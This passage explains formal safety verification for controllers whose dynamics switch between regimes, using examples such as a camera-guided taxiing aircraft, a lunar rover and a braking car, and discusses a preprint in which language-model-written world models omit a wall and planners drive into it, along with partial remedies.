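Here f gives the rate of change of the state. If V is positive at the start, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure. For a controller with a simple formula, the worst e can be calculated exactly. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the commands the controller can give for any estimate within the limits, then assume the worst command within those bounds. The result is still sound but more conservative.

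One study applied a verification method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s using camera images and fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. The researchers measured the perception network's errors on simulated images and set limits that covered an increasing share of them. The method proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline would stay safe for 20 seconds if its errors stayed within limits covering up to 99.68% of those measured. When the limits covered 99.7%, the worst errors they allowed could drive the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the steering controller remained safe.

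A coverage of 99.68% does not mean that 99.68% of runs are safe. The proof requires every error in a run to stay within the limits. If the controller used one image a second and the errors were independent, at least one of 20 errors would exceed them in

1 − 0.9968²⁰ ≈ 6%

of runs. With 20 images a second, the figure would be 72%. The aircraft might well stay on the runway in those runs, but the proof would not apply to them.

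In Lin and colleagues' second example, the regime changes the information the controller has but not how the vehicle moves. A lunar rover's position error grows in the dark by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis, and turning on the headlights resets it to zero. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so that it can save energy by turning on its lights only when necessary. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid, but this missed many unsafe states. In a separate test, the set-based tool NNV produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. Their method is impractical for systems with many state variables because it needs a value at every point of a grid, and the rover's grid already has 100 million points.

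An error limit works well for a distance but badly for a regime label, which is either right or wrong. A limit of zero assumes that the car always recognises ice. Any limit that permits a wrong label requires the braking network to be safe on ice with its regime input set to "dry", which is the shared-action condition again. Lin and colleagues point out that an engineer can always choose limits large enough to contain every error in use, but nobody knows in advance how large those limits must be. If glare can make an obstacle invisible, the limit may have to be so large that the method cannot prove anything.

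### The chance that every test misses a regime

A proof for dry and icy roads does not apply to a road covered in wet leaves. A solver can find gaps between the listed regimes, such as a friction value that no guard covers, but it cannot find a condition that nobody included in the model. Engineers usually have to discover such regimes by testing.

Suppose each test run meets the unlisted regime with probability r, so it misses it with probability 1 − r. If N runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all of them miss it is

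(1 − r)^N.

For r = 0.0024 and N = 1,000, this is about 9%. Reducing it to 1% would take 1,917 runs.

The same formula gives an upper bound on r from test runs. If 1,000 runs meet no unlisted regime, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that r is at most about 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that r is at most one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million such runs.

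These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that someone would notice the new regime. A thousand drives in July would probably never encounter ice, because they are not independent samples of a year's weather.

### Planners that run into the missing regime

The value r = 0.0024 comes from *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint from August about world models rather than controller verification. In its experiments, a language model uses examples and a written description to write a program that predicts how a simple system moves. An acceptance test then checks whether the program reproduces a sample of runs (usually 40) with random actions. If the program passes, a planner chooses actions by simulating them in it.

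In the cart experiment, a small reward lies to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. A planner with a correct model goes left. A planner whose model lacks the wall heads for the larger reward, hits the wall and keeps pushing until the run ends. The pendulum experiment has a hard stop instead of a wall. In the patch field, an object moves in a plane with two circular patches that stop it completely.

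| Missing regime | Random runs that touch it | Planned runs that touch it | Return with correct model | Return with incomplete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, wall at position 10 | 0.24% | 100% | 17.8 | 0.9 |
| Cart, wall at position 8 | 1.1% | 100% | 17.8 | 0.02 |
| Pendulum, stop at 1.4 radians | 2.0% | 100% | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| Patch field, two patches | 15% | 100% | 18.5 | 0 |

The table uses hand-written incomplete models, with 20 planned runs per row. It shows how much r can differ between tests and use. Random actions rarely take the cart to the wall, but the planner drives at it because the incomplete model predicts a large reward beyond the wall. The formula gives the chance that the tests miss the wall, not how often the cart will hit it. A planner with a different search method rarely looked that far ahead and lost almost nothing, so the damage also depends on how the system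 chooses its actions. Training a neural controller in a simulator that lacks a regime could cause the same problem as planning with an incomplete model.

A stricter acceptance test does not help. The incomplete model is exact except at the wall, so it passes at any tolerance unless a sampled run touches the wall.

### When the language models recovered the regime

Aguilar Martín then had two sizes of GPT-5.4 write the programs from descriptions that left out the wall, the stop or the patches. In 20 samples for the cart and 15 for the pendulum, no run touched the missing boundary. Every resulting program lacked that boundary, passed the acceptance test and led the planner into it. No learner can infer a regime from a sample that never enters it, so only prior knowledge or the written description could have supplied the missing regime.

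When a sample did include a contact, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Two of the other six programs covered only situations close to the observed contacts, and the acceptance test rejected them. The remaining four included the correct stop and a second one that does not exist. Three of these four passed a fresh set of test runs because none of the runs reached the nonexistent stop.

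The patch field was much harder. In 156 attempts with samples that included contacts, the language models never recovered the correct region, even when the patches were square. Their most common mistake was to replace a circular patch with everything on one side of a straight line. GPT-5.4 found the missing radius in all 20 attempts when the prompt gave the patches' shape and position, but it never succeeded when given only their shape. Similarly, an engineer could learn from icy-road data that ice matters and still model it incorrectly.

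Aguilar Martín designed all three systems to study this problem, and they are much simpler than a car on a road. The experiments show that a model can pass its tests and still fail badly in use, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Three partial remedies

Aguilar Martín argues that conformal bounds and safety filters built on an incomplete model do not account for what the model omits, but that a fallback controller verified independently of that model avoids this problem. An engineer can also try to allow for unlisted regimes directly.

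One way is to detect data that fit no listed regime. The filter that tracks plausible regimes can already do this, because readings that rule out both dry road and ice mean the road must be something else. Suppose the engineer forgot wet roads, where the tyres can deliver at most 5 m/s². At u = 2, the more accurate slip sensor reads between −0.3 and 0.3 on a dry road and between 0.7 and 1.3 on ice. If it reads between 0.2 and 0.8 on a wet road, a reading of 0.5 fits neither listed regime, but a reading of 0.25 looks like a dry road. The filter might then let the car get within 8 metres of the obstacle at 10 m/s. Full braking would stop it in 6.25 metres on a dry road, but on the wet road it needs 10 metres and hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. Hard braking would probably reveal the wet road, but by then the car could not stop in time.

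The proof now assumes that an unlisted regime becomes visible while the car can still react. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that avoids places where its model's predictions have failed. For the cart and pendulum, one contact was enough to prevent further trouble. In the patch field, the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 runs at the most distant setting. One contact does little harm to a simulated cart, but for a car it may be the crash that the proof was meant to exclude.

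Another remedy is to add a regime called "unknown", with dynamics broad enough to include conditions nobody has listed. For the braking car, the maximum deceleration b could take any value above some minimum. The distance needed to stop from 10 m/s then depends entirely on that minimum:

| Lowest deceleration allowed for | Distance needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m |
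| 0.5 m/s² | 100 m |
| 0 | no distance is enough |

This replaces the assumption that the road is either dry or icy with the weaker assumption that b never falls below the minimum. The model still leaves out other kinds of problem, such as a steep slope or an unseen trailer. The broad regime also means the car always has to drive as if the worst permitted surface lay ahead, because the regime includes everything a dry road can do, and so no reading that fits a dry road can rule it out. If the engineer activates "unknown" only after the readings have ruled out every listed regime, the car can drive faster, but its safety again depends on detecting the unlisted regime in time.

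A declared operating domain instead limits where the proof applies, for example to dry or icy asphalt, in daylight, at up to 15 m/s. The proof then assumes that the car stays inside the domain, and somebody has to enforce that. Some conditions are easy to check without a camera. The car can measure its speed and calculate the sun's altitude from the date, time and its position. Other conditions are as hard to check as the original regimes. To follow a rule against driving on wet leaves, the car or the person who sends it out must recognise wet leaves in time. Declaring the domain makes the assumption explicit, so the operator can record how often cars leave the domain and the engineer can include that rate in the failure budget.
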